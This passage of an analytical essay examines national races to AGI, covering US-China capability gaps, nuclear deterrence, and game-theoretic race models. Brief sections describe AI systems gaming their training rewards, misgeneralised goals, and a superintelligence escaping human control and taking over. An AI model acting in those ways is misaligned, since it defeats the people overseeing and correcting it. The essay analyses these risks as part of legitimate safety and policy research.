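# National races to AGI and the harm a winning state could do

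## The claim and the terms it depends on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Companies in the United States and China are trying to build one, and many people in Washington now describe this as a race between the two countries. The best-known fear about AGI is that it will escape human control and act on goals nobody meant to give it. Some writers also fear that it will obey a state that uses it against everyone else. The strongest form of this claim is that such a state could do as much harm as an escaped AI.

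The argument has four links:

1. Rivalry between states hurries the development of AGI.
2. The first state to build it gains great power over the others.
3. That state uses the power for narrow aims, meaning goals that serve one state, regime or leader at the expense of everyone else.
4. The result is as bad as what a misaligned AI would bring about, that is, an AI pursuing goals its developers and users did not intend.

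Any one of these can be false while the others are true, and the full claim needs all of them, so moderate confidence in each means low confidence in the full claim. Someone who gave each a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the full claim about 24 per cent (0.7⁴). The 70 per cent is only an illustration, since nobody has measured any of these probabilities. Unlike the rest, the comparison at the end is a judgement about two outcomes, and people could disagree about it even if they knew exactly what would happen.

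*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) questions whether the United States and China are in a race at all. It finds less secrecy and looser technology controls than in the nuclear arms race, and little in China's public statements or conduct to suggest that it is trying to reach superintelligence before the United States. It also warns that talk of a race could start one. Evidence against a race weakens the concern about haste more than the concern about what a winning state might do, because a state that reached AGI slowly and without a rival would still hold whatever power AGI brings and could still abuse it.

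Being first may bring little power if rivals soon catch up through their own work or theft. It may bring none if the AI escapes, because then nobody in the winning state holds the power. The harm in that case belongs under loss of control, which means that no human can any longer correct or stop an AI system. Rendall and colleagues describe this in terms of international relations, writing that a state with a decisive lead could turn anarchy among states into hierarchy, but that an escaped superintelligence might itself be at the top of that hierarchy.

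A winner might also use its lead sparingly. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) assumes for the sake of argument that states care most about their own survival, because those who want America to race say it must do so to avoid being dominated, not to expand. A state with that motive could stop once it was safe. Or it could decide that it would never be safe until every rival had permanently disarmed, in which case its defensive motive would lead to something close to a narrow aim.

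Finally, a state could win, behave selfishly and do enormous harm, yet leave humanity alive to recover. Whether this is equally bad depends partly on whose interests are considered. Katzke and Futerman observe that a state concerned only with its own survival would rate being at an enemy's total mercy as a worst case alongside human extinction, while humanity as a whole has more at stake in extinction.

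### AGI, superintelligence and a decisive lead

Writers define AGI differently. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, defines it as AI with human-level abilities across a broad range of cognitive skills. Rendall and colleagues require it to match the most competent people at most tasks, which is much harder. Superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human in nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues suggest it might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice.

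Much of the argument about national power is about superintelligence, even when people use the term AGI. Katzke and Futerman focus on superintelligence because the case for military dominance is clearest there. With AGI, they say, a state might gain its advantage by spreading the technology through its economy, and the state that does this best may not be the one that built AGI first.

The two are linked by the idea that AGI would soon lead to more capable AI. Bengio explains that training a large model takes tens of thousands of chips, and that once training is over, the developer can run many copies at once. If each copy could do AI research as well as a laboratory's few best researchers, the developer would have the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of extra researchers. Some experts think that superintelligence could then follow within a few months to a few years. Researchers call this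 runaway progress an intelligence explosion. The hypothesis is contested. Rendall and colleagues take it seriously, but they also report the sceptics' reply that the most brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production before they change much.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on all rivals. Katzke and Futerman's "decisive military advantage" is the military form of this. A state could have the world's best AI, its richest economy and its strongest army, and still lack either advantage if a rival could credibly threaten to destroy one of its cities. The advantage is also relative, so a system that would give a state complete dominance over rivals with nothing like it would give very little if those rivals had its equal.

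### What an obedient AI leaves open

Rendall and colleagues describe the main ways misalignment can arise. Designers may specify the wrong objective and get what they literally asked for, like the sorcerer's apprentice. Training by reward uses the reward as a stand-in for what people want, and capable systems often find ways of collecting it that nobody intended. Good behaviour in training is also weak evidence of a system's goal, since many different goals would produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour after deployment. None of this requires the system to wish anyone ill. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with someone in charge of a hydroelectric project who floods an anthill without having anything against ants.

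A controller-aligned AI has none of these faults. It reliably does what its controllers want, whether or not their aims are good for others. Suppose that a government facing mass protests tells such a system to identify the organisers from phone and payment records, draw up arrest lists, write broadcasts justifying the arrests, and predict where the next crowd will gather. The system does all of this accurately and hides nothing from its operators. An engineer who inspected it for misalignment would find nothing to repair, because it has no goal that the government did not give it. Its reliability does not benefit the people arrested, who would have been better off if the system had made more mistakes.

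Technical success in alignment would settle whether an AI obeys, but not whom it obeys or for what purpose. One could argue that an AI should count as aligned only if it would refuse harmful orders. Katzke and Futerman suggest something similar. People want soldiers to refuse illegal orders, and for the same reason a superintelligence would have to put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions. But a government would see an AI that refused its orders as faulty. Somebody also has to choose the principles, and the government may well have the most influence over that choice. Rendall and colleagues expect states and leaders to demand AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's. If they are right, the people ordering the AI will not ask for one that refuses them.

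Bengio separates these dangers because misuse by the people who control an AI may need different remedies from loss of control, and a remedy for one danger can make another worse. He gives the example of a state that races to AGI to get there before its adversaries, which could greatly increase both the threat to democracy and the risk of a rogue AI.

"The state" is also ambiguous, since it may mean the citizens, the regime or the leader. In the example above, the citizens want to assemble without arrest and the regime wants to survive the protests. The leader may want, for example, to rule without the party, generals or courts he now depends on, which would alarm the regime too. An AI that served "the country" would in practice have to serve one of them against the others.

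Katzke and Futerman argue that democracies have this problem as much as other states. The few people who controlled an American superintelligence, whether in one company, at the head of a project or in the national security establishment, would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the United States, and a coup would be far more likely to succeed. Rendall and colleagues likewise write that an American monopoly could empower "*internal* dictators". Bengio mentions the self-coup, in which people who already hold office throw off the limits on it. He says AI might matter more here than earlier technologies did because modern democracy grew up when no single person could easily defeat a majority that could communicate and act together, and whoever held the first superintelligence might be able to. When Bengio wrote, in 2024, the most advanced AI development was entirely in private hands,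 so the person giving the orders need not be an official.

### How the idea developed

Much of the argument's vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which considered whether the first project to build a superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage over the rest of the world. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that superintelligence would bring complete military dominance. He concluded that the United States should build it first, in part because he feared that it could entrench totalitarian rule.

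Katzke and Futerman replied in December 2024 with an argument addressed to people who already believe that superintelligence would overwhelm the armies of great powers. If it would, they argue, rivals have a strong reason to attack the project before it succeeds, losing control of the system would be a catastrophe for the state that built it, and those who did keep control would have overwhelming power over their fellow citizens. On this view, the assumptions that make a race attractive also make it dangerous. The paper takes no position on how likely superintelligence is to escape control, or on whether it would confer such a military advantage.

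Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, also name three dangers of a race, but their list is different: a rival may take the lead, the contest may set off a war, and humanity may lose control of AI. They say losing control could be far worse than the other two. They mention dictatorship at home only in passing, in their reply to Aschenbrenner.

This last judgement is hard to reconcile with the claim that a winning state could be as harmful as a misaligned AI, since a rival's victory is one of the dangers they rank lower. Katzke and Futerman treat their three dangers as barriers a state would have to get past one after another, and their case for cooperation does not depend on which is worst for humanity. So a reader could accept both papers' warnings about racing and still reject the comparison, which needs its own arguments.

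### Evidence about something that has not happened

By late 2026, AI can do some things that very few people can, but it still fails at others that a competent researcher does routinely. In November, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a computer-checkable proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a problem that had been open since 1859 (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof's author, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, credits much of the work to the company's model Claude, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The same month, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported that it had asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable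 Tasks* (2026). People dispute whether AGI has arrived, but superintelligence remains hypothetical, as Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* notes, and no public evidence suggests that any state has it.

All the evidence about what a winning state would do is therefore indirect. Strategists reason from the incentives that states face, and game theorists turn those incentives into formal models, whose results are only as good as their assumptions. Philosophers compare the two outcomes morally. Historians can look at what states did with earlier technological leads, though none of those leads involved a machine that could plan and act for itself. War games, written scenarios and surveys record what people do or expect when asked to imagine the situation. The only evidence of how real states handle real AI comes from what governments already say and do about it, including how they use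 it on their own populations, and that AI is much weaker than the kind the argument is about.

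## Whether the first state to build AGI could dominate the others

When a state first builds AGI, it has gained only software, and its army, factories and money are the same as before. To dominate other states, it has to use that software to gain power over them before they get AGI too. The proposed ways of doing this are using AI to speed up AI research, running very large numbers of copied AI workers, growing its economy faster than everyone else's, developing weapons faster, and carrying out cyber attacks. A state could pursue all of these at once, and faster AI research would help with the rest.

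### How a small lead could grow

If AI speeds up AI research, the resulting intelligence explosion could extend beyond software. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI could also improve the design and mass production of AI chips. They report a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, more than half of whom thought there was at least a 50% chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. That forecast is for the whole world, though, and a speed-up that every country shared equally would not make any of them dominant. The worry is how far ahead the leader could get before the follower's progress also speeds up.

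A lead of a few months could become a large gap in capability if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose one state is four months ahead of another, and AI capability doubles every four months. The leader's AI is then twice as capable as the follower's. Suppose the leader then builds a system that speeds up its research so much that capability doubles every month. The follower needs four more months to reach that system. In that time the leader's capability doubles four times, so its AI becomes 16 times as capable as the follower's (2⁴ = 16). After that, both states' capabilities double every month, and the leader's AI remains 16 times as capable.

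This calculation leaves out nearly everything that might decide the outcome. Nobody knows what "twice as capable" means for a system that writes code, designs weapons and drafts treaties, or whether being 16 times as capable would win a war. Progress may slow when developers run short of chips or electricity, or have to wait for the results of experiments. A follower with fewer chips might fall further behind than calculated, or it might steal the leader's model and catch up immediately. The leader is also still only four months ahead, so if a new type of weapon takes two years to enter service, the follower's version would arrive four months after the leader's, unless AI also shortens those two years.

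A state that is behind in AI can catch up by copying the leader as well as by stealing from it. Chinese companies can train their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice known as distillation, and adopt efficiency gains that American laboratories have already proven. Spies can steal secrets or a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without these methods.

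But much of this depends on the leader releasing its models. ChinaTalk expects that if American companies held their models back longer, Chinese companies would have less to learn from and the true gap might widen. A government seeking dominance would presumably keep its best system secret, so its lead could last longer than present experience suggests, if it could keep spies out.

AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* argues that neither the United States nor China is likely to gain a lead large enough for hegemony, because that would require a breakthrough the leader could defend. It adds that even many bullish researchers are increasingly sceptical of a sudden takeoff. Taken with the 2023 survey, this mostly shows that expert opinion cannot settle the question.

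### Copied workers and economic growth

Bengio's point that a developer could run the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of extra researchers applies to other work too. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns that a small group could use a huge AI workforce to seize power over existing institutions, or amass enough wealth to make them obsolete. This would require AI agents that can do whole jobs by themselves. RAND, an American research organisation, models a world with such agents, which can also replicate themselves, separately from a world in which AI only assists people. In the second, a state's output still depends heavily on how many skilled people it has.

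The number of copies a country can run depends on its chips, and the American lead in chips is much larger than its lead in models. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* says the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* gives the United States about 75 per cent of the world's performance in clusters of AI chips in May 2025 and China 15 per cent, a factor of five. The measures differ, but on either one the United States could run many more copies than China even if both had the same model. Anyone who stole the weights would still need chips to run them. But this advantage comes from having more chips, so a country can have it without being first to AGI.

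*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models when an early economic lead would fade and when it would compound. The model tracks the gaps between two competing economies in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, how much hardware they have and, in some versions, how much capital they have. Better AI encourages wider use, wider use generates experience that improves the AI, and the profits pay for more hardware. The spread of technology to the follower and the time investment takes to adjust both counteract this feedback. In a simplified example, if feedback widened a gap by 30 per cent a year and imitation narrowed it by 20 per cent, the gap would keep growing, but it would gradually close if those rates were swapped.

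Nobody knows the real figures, so Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions. In some the follower catches up, and in others even a modest lead compounds into extreme dominance. An intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself, is enough to produce that dominance, but reinvested profits or learning from use can also produce it without one. A follower that acts while the gap is small does much better than one that waits.

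This shows that lasting economic dominance is possible under the assumptions, but not how likely it is. The assumptions also favour the leader: AGI can replace human labour perfectly, it works reliably when deployed, and nobody misuses it or loses control of it. A state whose economy permanently outgrows its rivals' would still have to turn that advantage into the power to make them obey.

### From an invention to a weapon in service

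In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon imagines an AGI that has a brilliant idea for making drone swarms work. People would still have to build the factories and work out the production process, and the armed forces would then have to learn to fight with the drones. Each stage involves thousands of small decisions by people with different goals and information. Fearon concludes that the greatest military benefit may go to whichever country uses AGI to make its defence industry radically more efficient, which he thinks depends more on the country's society and government than on its AGI.

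The researchers Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe argue more generally that wide adoption of a technology matters more than inventing it. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, similarly argues that in the contest with China, the military advantage may lie with whoever can field AI fastest across its forces. It says that the American military can take over a year to certify a supplier and its model, and that China installs 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots. Chan testified to the House select committee on China that Chinese policymakers want AI in manufacturing, health care and other sectors and are not aiming at AGI itself.

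Some of the evidence for a Chinese lead in adoption is weak. The Cipher Brief counts 700 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models, but downloads are little evidence that any factory produces more. The argument is also stronger if AGI arrives gradually than if it arrives suddenly. People were slow to learn to use electricity and computers, but an AGI could do some of the learning for them, by redesigning the production line or writing the training manual. Persuading a general to give up the tanks he already has would be harder. The argument depends heavily on how much AGI would shorten the whole process, and we can't settle that with examples from technologies that needed people at every stage.

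### The problem of nuclear retaliation

Even if the leading state had a much larger economy and much better conventional weapons than a nuclear-armed rival, invading that rival would still be very dangerous. Fearon explains that before nuclear weapons, a country's ability to resist invasion depended on the size of its forces, which in turn depended on the size of its economy. Nuclear weapons let a country destroy an enemy's population without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads but has not been able to make North Korea give up its own.

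Fearon compares intense conflict between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side could expect to win, and such conflict today to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can outbid the stronger if it cares more about what is at stake, and a government fighting for its survival cares a great deal.

To escape this, he argues, the leader would need either a first strike that disarms its rival or a nearly perfect defence. To disarm its rival, it would have to find and destroy every missile submarine at sea at about the same time. It would also have to deal with launchers that move by road, bombers that may be hidden or already in the air, and weapons in deep bunkers. AGI might be very good at combining readings from many sensors, but the sensors have to be in the right places and the missiles have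 to hit. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right on the first attempt, with no realistic rehearsal, and Fearon doubts that any AI could reliably estimate the chance of success. He also draws on Edward Geist, who argues that the sensor problem may be too hard for any computer and that a defender can make it harder by adding decoys.

The leader could instead try to use cyberattacks to stop nuclear launch orders from getting through. This needs no new factories, so a lead in software would probably matter more here than anywhere else. Fearon replies that states already keep nuclear systems partly disconnected from outside networks and could do so much more rigorously. Some orders have to go by radio, but he would be surprised if those couldn't be protected, for instance with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. He also expects any disruption to be temporary, so the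 attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before its victim restored contact.

Missile defence has to be almost perfect because one warhead can destroy a city centre. If a rival launched 200 warheads and the defence stopped 98 per cent of them, four would still arrive. The rival could also add decoys, use missiles that change course unpredictably, or smuggle small nuclear devices into the leading state's territory in advance. Fearon notes that Russia's worries about American missile defence seem to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range. He adds that if AGI made it possible to detect submarines throughout the oceans, they could hide in Lake Superior or Lake Baikal.

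These are reasons to think a rival could keep its ability to retaliate, but Fearon accepts that restoring deterrence could bring its own risks. A world in which states hide nuclear bombs in each other's cities is more dangerous than this one. Countermeasures would also take time, so a state with a large arsenal and an AI that suddenly became good at finding targets might have a temporary advantage. Fearon thinks a deliberate strike would still be unlikely because so few leaders would find it worth the risk. But fear of such a strike might lead rivals to launch a preventive attack.

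Fearon is impatient with arguments that assume AGI has whatever power their next step requires. He admits he has no answer if AGI can brainwash a rival's leaders, but in that case there may be worse problems than nuclear weapons. He prefers to ask what even a superintelligence could not do. For example, it could not predict which way a general will attack if the general decides by tossing a coin in private, because it would lack the information. A believer in superintelligence can correctly reply that people are bad at imagining what something much cleverer than them would do, but this is compatible with almost any conclusion, so it is weak evidence that dominance is likely.

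Some people who expect superintelligence soon still treat it as unresolved whether the leading state could dominate the others. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) think that AI will probably surpass people in every strategically relevant activity and that loss of control is the default result. Yet they list turning a lead into a decisive advantage among the difficult challenges for a US government project to dominate AI, and they include how the project might do this among their open research questions.

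Even if Fearon is right that the winner would probably lack a decisive strategic advantage, it might still dominate weaker countries and could do great harm to many people. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and some have no ally who would use them on their behalf. Fearon agrees that early users of AGI on the battlefield might defeat such countries, or take territory that a nuclear-armed state did not consider vital. If a state's AI were far better than its rivals' at both finding intruders in its own networks and disabling enemy communications, it could greatly help conventional operations, at least for a time. Nuclear threats are also a poor defense against propaganda or economic pressure, since no single act may be serious enough to justify a nuclear war.

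### How far ahead the United States is

All of these routes need a lead, so the size of the current one matters. On most 2026 measures American models are ahead of Chinese ones, but estimates of the lead range from almost nothing to about nine months. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes two kinds of gap. The backward-looking gap is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. The forward-looking gap is a forecast of how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. Dominance depends on the forward-looking gap, but published figures usually give the backward-looking one.

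On an index that Epoch AI, a research organisation, compiles from many capability tests, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months. The 80,000 Hours piece on chips gives a gap of six and a half months. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, about eight months behind. The Cipher Brief says two to three months but gives no source.

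Other estimates compare scores. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from 9 per cent in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of about 3 per cent. These figures are consistent with a lag of several months. A model that scores 94 when the leader scores 100 is 6 per cent behind, whether the leader took a month or a year to gain the last six points.

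Easy tests also make models look alike. Bloomberg Businessweek asked seven American and Chinese models to build a website for an imaginary coffee shop, and most built a fully working one, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026). The models differed more in price, with the work costing $11.91 on Moonshot's Kimi K3 and $48.99 on Anthropic's Fable 5. The article describes Kimi K3 as practically matching Anthropic's best model. That may be fair for someone who needs a website, but the test is much weaker evidence about who would automate AI research first.

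The measured gap between American and Chinese models also depends on which tests are used and who runs them. The Decoder reports that DeepSeek presented V4 as roughly equal to current American models, whereas US government tests, some of them private, placed it closer to the older GPT-5 in everything except mathematics. SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) found a gap of 1.4 to 6.8 per cent in March, depending on the metric. It also found that developers' own scores were about five percentage points too high on average, with no significant difference between American and Chinese developers. Such exaggeration would make both sides look better without necessarily changing the gap between them.

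Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download, have lagged closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. Many Chinese models are open-weight, so people easily mistake this for a comparison of countries, but it compares models by how they are released, regardless of where they were developed.

Finally, the measured gap between American and Chinese models can change within weeks. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the best American model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese one 47, a gap of 28 per cent. Seven weeks earlier, China Daily had reported a gap of 3 per cent. Between the two reports, American companies had released stronger models, and Artificial Analysis had changed its method in a way that counted slightly against the Chinese ones. Tom's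 Hardware also suggests that tighter controls on rented chips and on distillation could extend the lag to nine months.

Six or seven months is a reasonable summary of the estimates that measure the gap in time. In the illustrative calculation above, a lead of six and a half months would make the leader's AI about 3 times as capable if capability doubled every four months, and about 90 times as capable if it doubled every month. So the size of the present gap matters less than whether progress speeds up, and we can't predict that from any of these measurements. They also compare models that companies have released, whereas a state seeking dominance would rely on an unreleased one.

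### How each side could gain or lose

Jacob Stokes puts these considerations into one framework in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, a report that the Center for a New American Security in Washington published in August 2026. Being first would not bring supremacy automatically, he argues, because a state has to convert AGI into economic growth, political influence and military advantage. As Il Quotidiano del Sud's *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (2026) summarises the report, AGI could shift power through five channels:

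- faster growth and greater productive capacity;
- more influence over the world's information;
- new military capabilities;
- the risk of losing control of the systems;
- wider political consequences.

A country could gain in one of these ways and lose in another. The United States has far more chips to run AGI on, while China has more factory robots for it to direct. If people around the world got their answers from free Chinese models, Beijing might gain influence over information even if an American company built AGI first. Losing control of AGI could cancel the winner's gains. The leading country could also suffer politically, for example if AGI put millions of its citizens out of work before the government had a plan for them.

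Stokes also observes that China seems to be taking a partly different technical path, investing more in robots and other AI that acts in the physical world. Some researchers think this could be another route to more general intelligence. If so, each country might reach something it called AGI, with different strengths, and there might be no agreement on which was first. Spies would struggle to establish this. Stokes notes that AI is in many ways harder to monitor than a nuclear programme, because chips, data centres, energy and skilled staff all have civilian uses and so do not prove that a secret project exists.

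## Game-theoretic models of the race

A government deciding how fast to build AGI does not know whether the first state to have it could dominate the others, so it has to act on its beliefs about that and about what its rivals will do. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose result for each player depends on what the others choose. A modeller lists the players, the options each one has, and a number (a payoff) for how much each player values each possible outcome. The modeller then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice.

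Modellers disagree about whether states are bound to race. Much of the disagreement comes from their different assumptions about how bad a rival's victory would be for a state, compared with a disaster that ruins everyone.

### How racing erodes safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model that later papers still use. The players are teams, which could be companies or states. Each team has a capability c, its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

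Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with enmity 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with enmity 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The paper leaves out enmity above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can let it win. This is worth s(1 − e) to the follower, because with probability s the AI is safe and the follower has to live with its rival's success. Or the follower can cut its own precautions until it just overtakes. It then has to go below the leader's safety level by slightly more than the gap, to about s − Δ, and winning at that level is worth about s − Δ. So overtaking pays if

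s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader can therefore raise its safety as far as Δ/e without giving the follower a reason to overtake. Going higher would lose it the race, and going lower would add risk with no benefit. Safety cannot exceed 1, so the leader's safety is the smaller of 1 and Δ/e, which matches the paper's result.

With a gap of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3, so there is a 70 per cent chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40 per cent. The follower's expected payoff is then 0.3 whether it lets the leader win (0.6 × 0.5) or overtakes (0.6 − 0.3), so it gains nothing by reducing its own safety to overtake. Once enmity is 0.3 or less, the leader can choose complete safety without giving the follower a reason to overtake.

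The leader wins in all of these cases, but the possibility of being overtaken is enough to make it careless. The formula also partly supports a common argument for building up a lead, that the leader can later use it to improve safety. But the model takes the gap and the enmity as given. A state that hurried to widen its lead might alarm its rival, and if enmity rose as fast as the gap, the leader would be no safer than before.

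States can probably cut corners in more ways than a model with a single safety variable can represent. Katzke and Futerman expect racing states to move money and people from research on controlling AI to research on making it more capable, and perhaps to choose quicker but more dangerous technical routes. They also argue that a decisive advantage would probably require very rapid progress, because otherwise rivals could keep up. On this argument, a safe win is hardest in the scenario where winning matters most, because control methods that worked on one system might fail on a much more capable one, and researchers would have little time to find new ones.

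### Whether knowing more about a rival helps

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make the race more dangerous. They compared three situations: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows everyone's. The table gives the chance of disaster in a race between two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas. The first column of figures is for teams whose capability varies so much that it matters more than risk-taking, and the second is for teams whose capability varies so little that one can gain a lot by taking more risks.

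| What the teams know | Capability between 0 and 2, enmity 1 | Capability between 0 and 0.5, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is always at least as safe as public or private knowledge. A team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting precautions would change the result, but it knows that cutting them would make its own AI more dangerous if it won anyway. When teams know everyone's capability (public knowledge), the winner cuts precautions whenever its closest rival is near. When each team knows only its own capability (private knowledge), it cuts precautions if it is weak, so a winner is likely to have cut them only if all the teams are weak. This explains why private knowledge is safer than public knowledge in one column and more dangerous in the other.

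*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models players who can react to each other, and nearly reverses the case for secrecy between rivals. The players are two firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm can race, slow down or pause at any moment. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety research, there is some risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits.

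If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, always racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm whose rival always races would gain by slowing down for a while. At intermediate risk, both racing and "pacing", in which the firms keep level with safety research, are equilibria. In one of the paper's examples, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 1, and safety advances at half the maximum speed of development. Of the two, only racing is an equilibrium when a measure of the risk is below 0.5, only pacing is when it is above 1, and both are in between. In that middle range both firms generally do better by pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone if the other is determined to race.

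Fudenberg and Koh then let firms hide a new system for a fixed time before releasing it. A firm that breaks the pace can build a bigger lead before its rival notices, so cheating is more attractive. At intermediate risk, pacing can break down altogether if the delay is long enough.

Timing explains most of the difference between these results. Armstrong's teams choose once and can't respond to each other, so they can use information only to decide how much safety to give up. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can detect cheating and respond by racing, so information also deters cheating. For states, this suggests that it helps to know whether a rival is breaking its promises, but may hurt to know that the rival is only slightly behind. Unfortunately, an inspector would probably find out both. Fudenberg and Koh's firms also have less to fear than states do, because a firm that falls behind loses profit,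 while a state could be conquered.

Evidence on how people behave in such games is limited. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants' willingness to develop unsafely depended on their position in the race and their opponent's earlier behaviour. Unsafe development was attractive when it gave them a chance to recover from a disadvantage, and it persisted even when they faced a substantial risk themselves. This fits the idea that the pressure comes from the follower. But the finding comes from exploratory analyses, and the participants played a simplified game without the advisers or enemies that a government has.

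### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Many arguments about the race depend on which of two simple games it resembles. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced than if both did. In a trust dilemma, each side would rather hold back if the other does, and should race only if it expects the other to race. A promise of restraint could therefore be enough to prevent a race in a trust dilemma if each side believes the other, but it is useless in a prisoner's dilemma unless something else changes the payoffs.

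*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma and then disputes it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing adds dangers its supporters leave out, that winning may be worth less than they think, and that racing makes a rival more likely to race. They ask readers to consider only the order of the payoffs in their tables, not the exact numbers. The order is enough to identify the game, but not to work out how much a government needs to trust its rival.

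Katzke and Futerman argue that the race is a trust dilemma, and they illustrate it with this table:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 10, 10 | 2, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

By convention, the first number in each cell is the payoff of the player who chooses the row. Under this convention, the table doesn't show a trust dilemma. If its rival raced, a state would get 2 by holding back and only 1 by racing too, so it should always hold back. The table matches the paper's argument only if the column player's payoff comes first, so that a state that holds back while its rival races gets 0 and the rival gets 2.

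Suppose a state thinks there is a probability q that the other will hold back. The expected value of holding back is then 10q, and that of racing is 2q + 1(1 − q), or q + 1. The state should therefore hold back if 10q > q + 1, that is, if q is more than 1/9, or about 11 per cent. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, the condition would be 3q > q + 1, and q would have to be more than 1/2. Katzke and Futerman conclude more generally that the more states gain from mutual restraint, the less sure each needs to be that the other will hold back.

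The threshold also depends on how bad it is to be the only one who held back. In the table, that outcome is one point worse than a race in which both take part. Katzke and Futerman could defend this by saying that a race would probably end in war, loss of control or domination anyway. But a frightened government might put being left behind at −20. The game would still be a trust dilemma, but the government should then hold back only if 10q − 20(1 − q) > q + 1, which requires q to be more than about 72 per cent.

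Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a state builds superintelligence although it knows that this might kill everyone. The United States is about to succeed and thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling the result. It also thinks that if it stops, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will go ahead, which would lead to either loss of control or Chinese dominance, outcomes it regards as equally bad. It therefore builds, because it sees a 10 per cent chance of the worst outcome if it does, compared with 20 per cent if it stops.

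The example depends on treating Chinese dominance as being as bad as losing control. Suppose China's project would also have a 10 per cent chance of losing control. Stopping would then carry a 2 per cent chance of loss of control (20 per cent of 10 per cent), compared with 10 per cent for building. Someone who cared only about human survival would stop. A government that cared about both outcomes should build only if it thought Chinese dominance was at least 44 per cent as bad as loss of control, since 0.2 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.44) is about 0.1.

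The example is also hard to fit to the table. In the example, the United States builds even though it thinks China is 80 per cent likely to hold back, far above the 1/9 needed to justify restraint in the table. This is because the example counts only two dangers. In the table, building alone is worth 2 points out of 10, presumably because it could also provoke a war or give a few people at home too much power. A government that dismissed those dangers might rate building alone above mutual restraint. It would then be in a prisoner's dilemma, and telling it that both sides would gain from restraint would not change its choice.

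### What decides which game states are in

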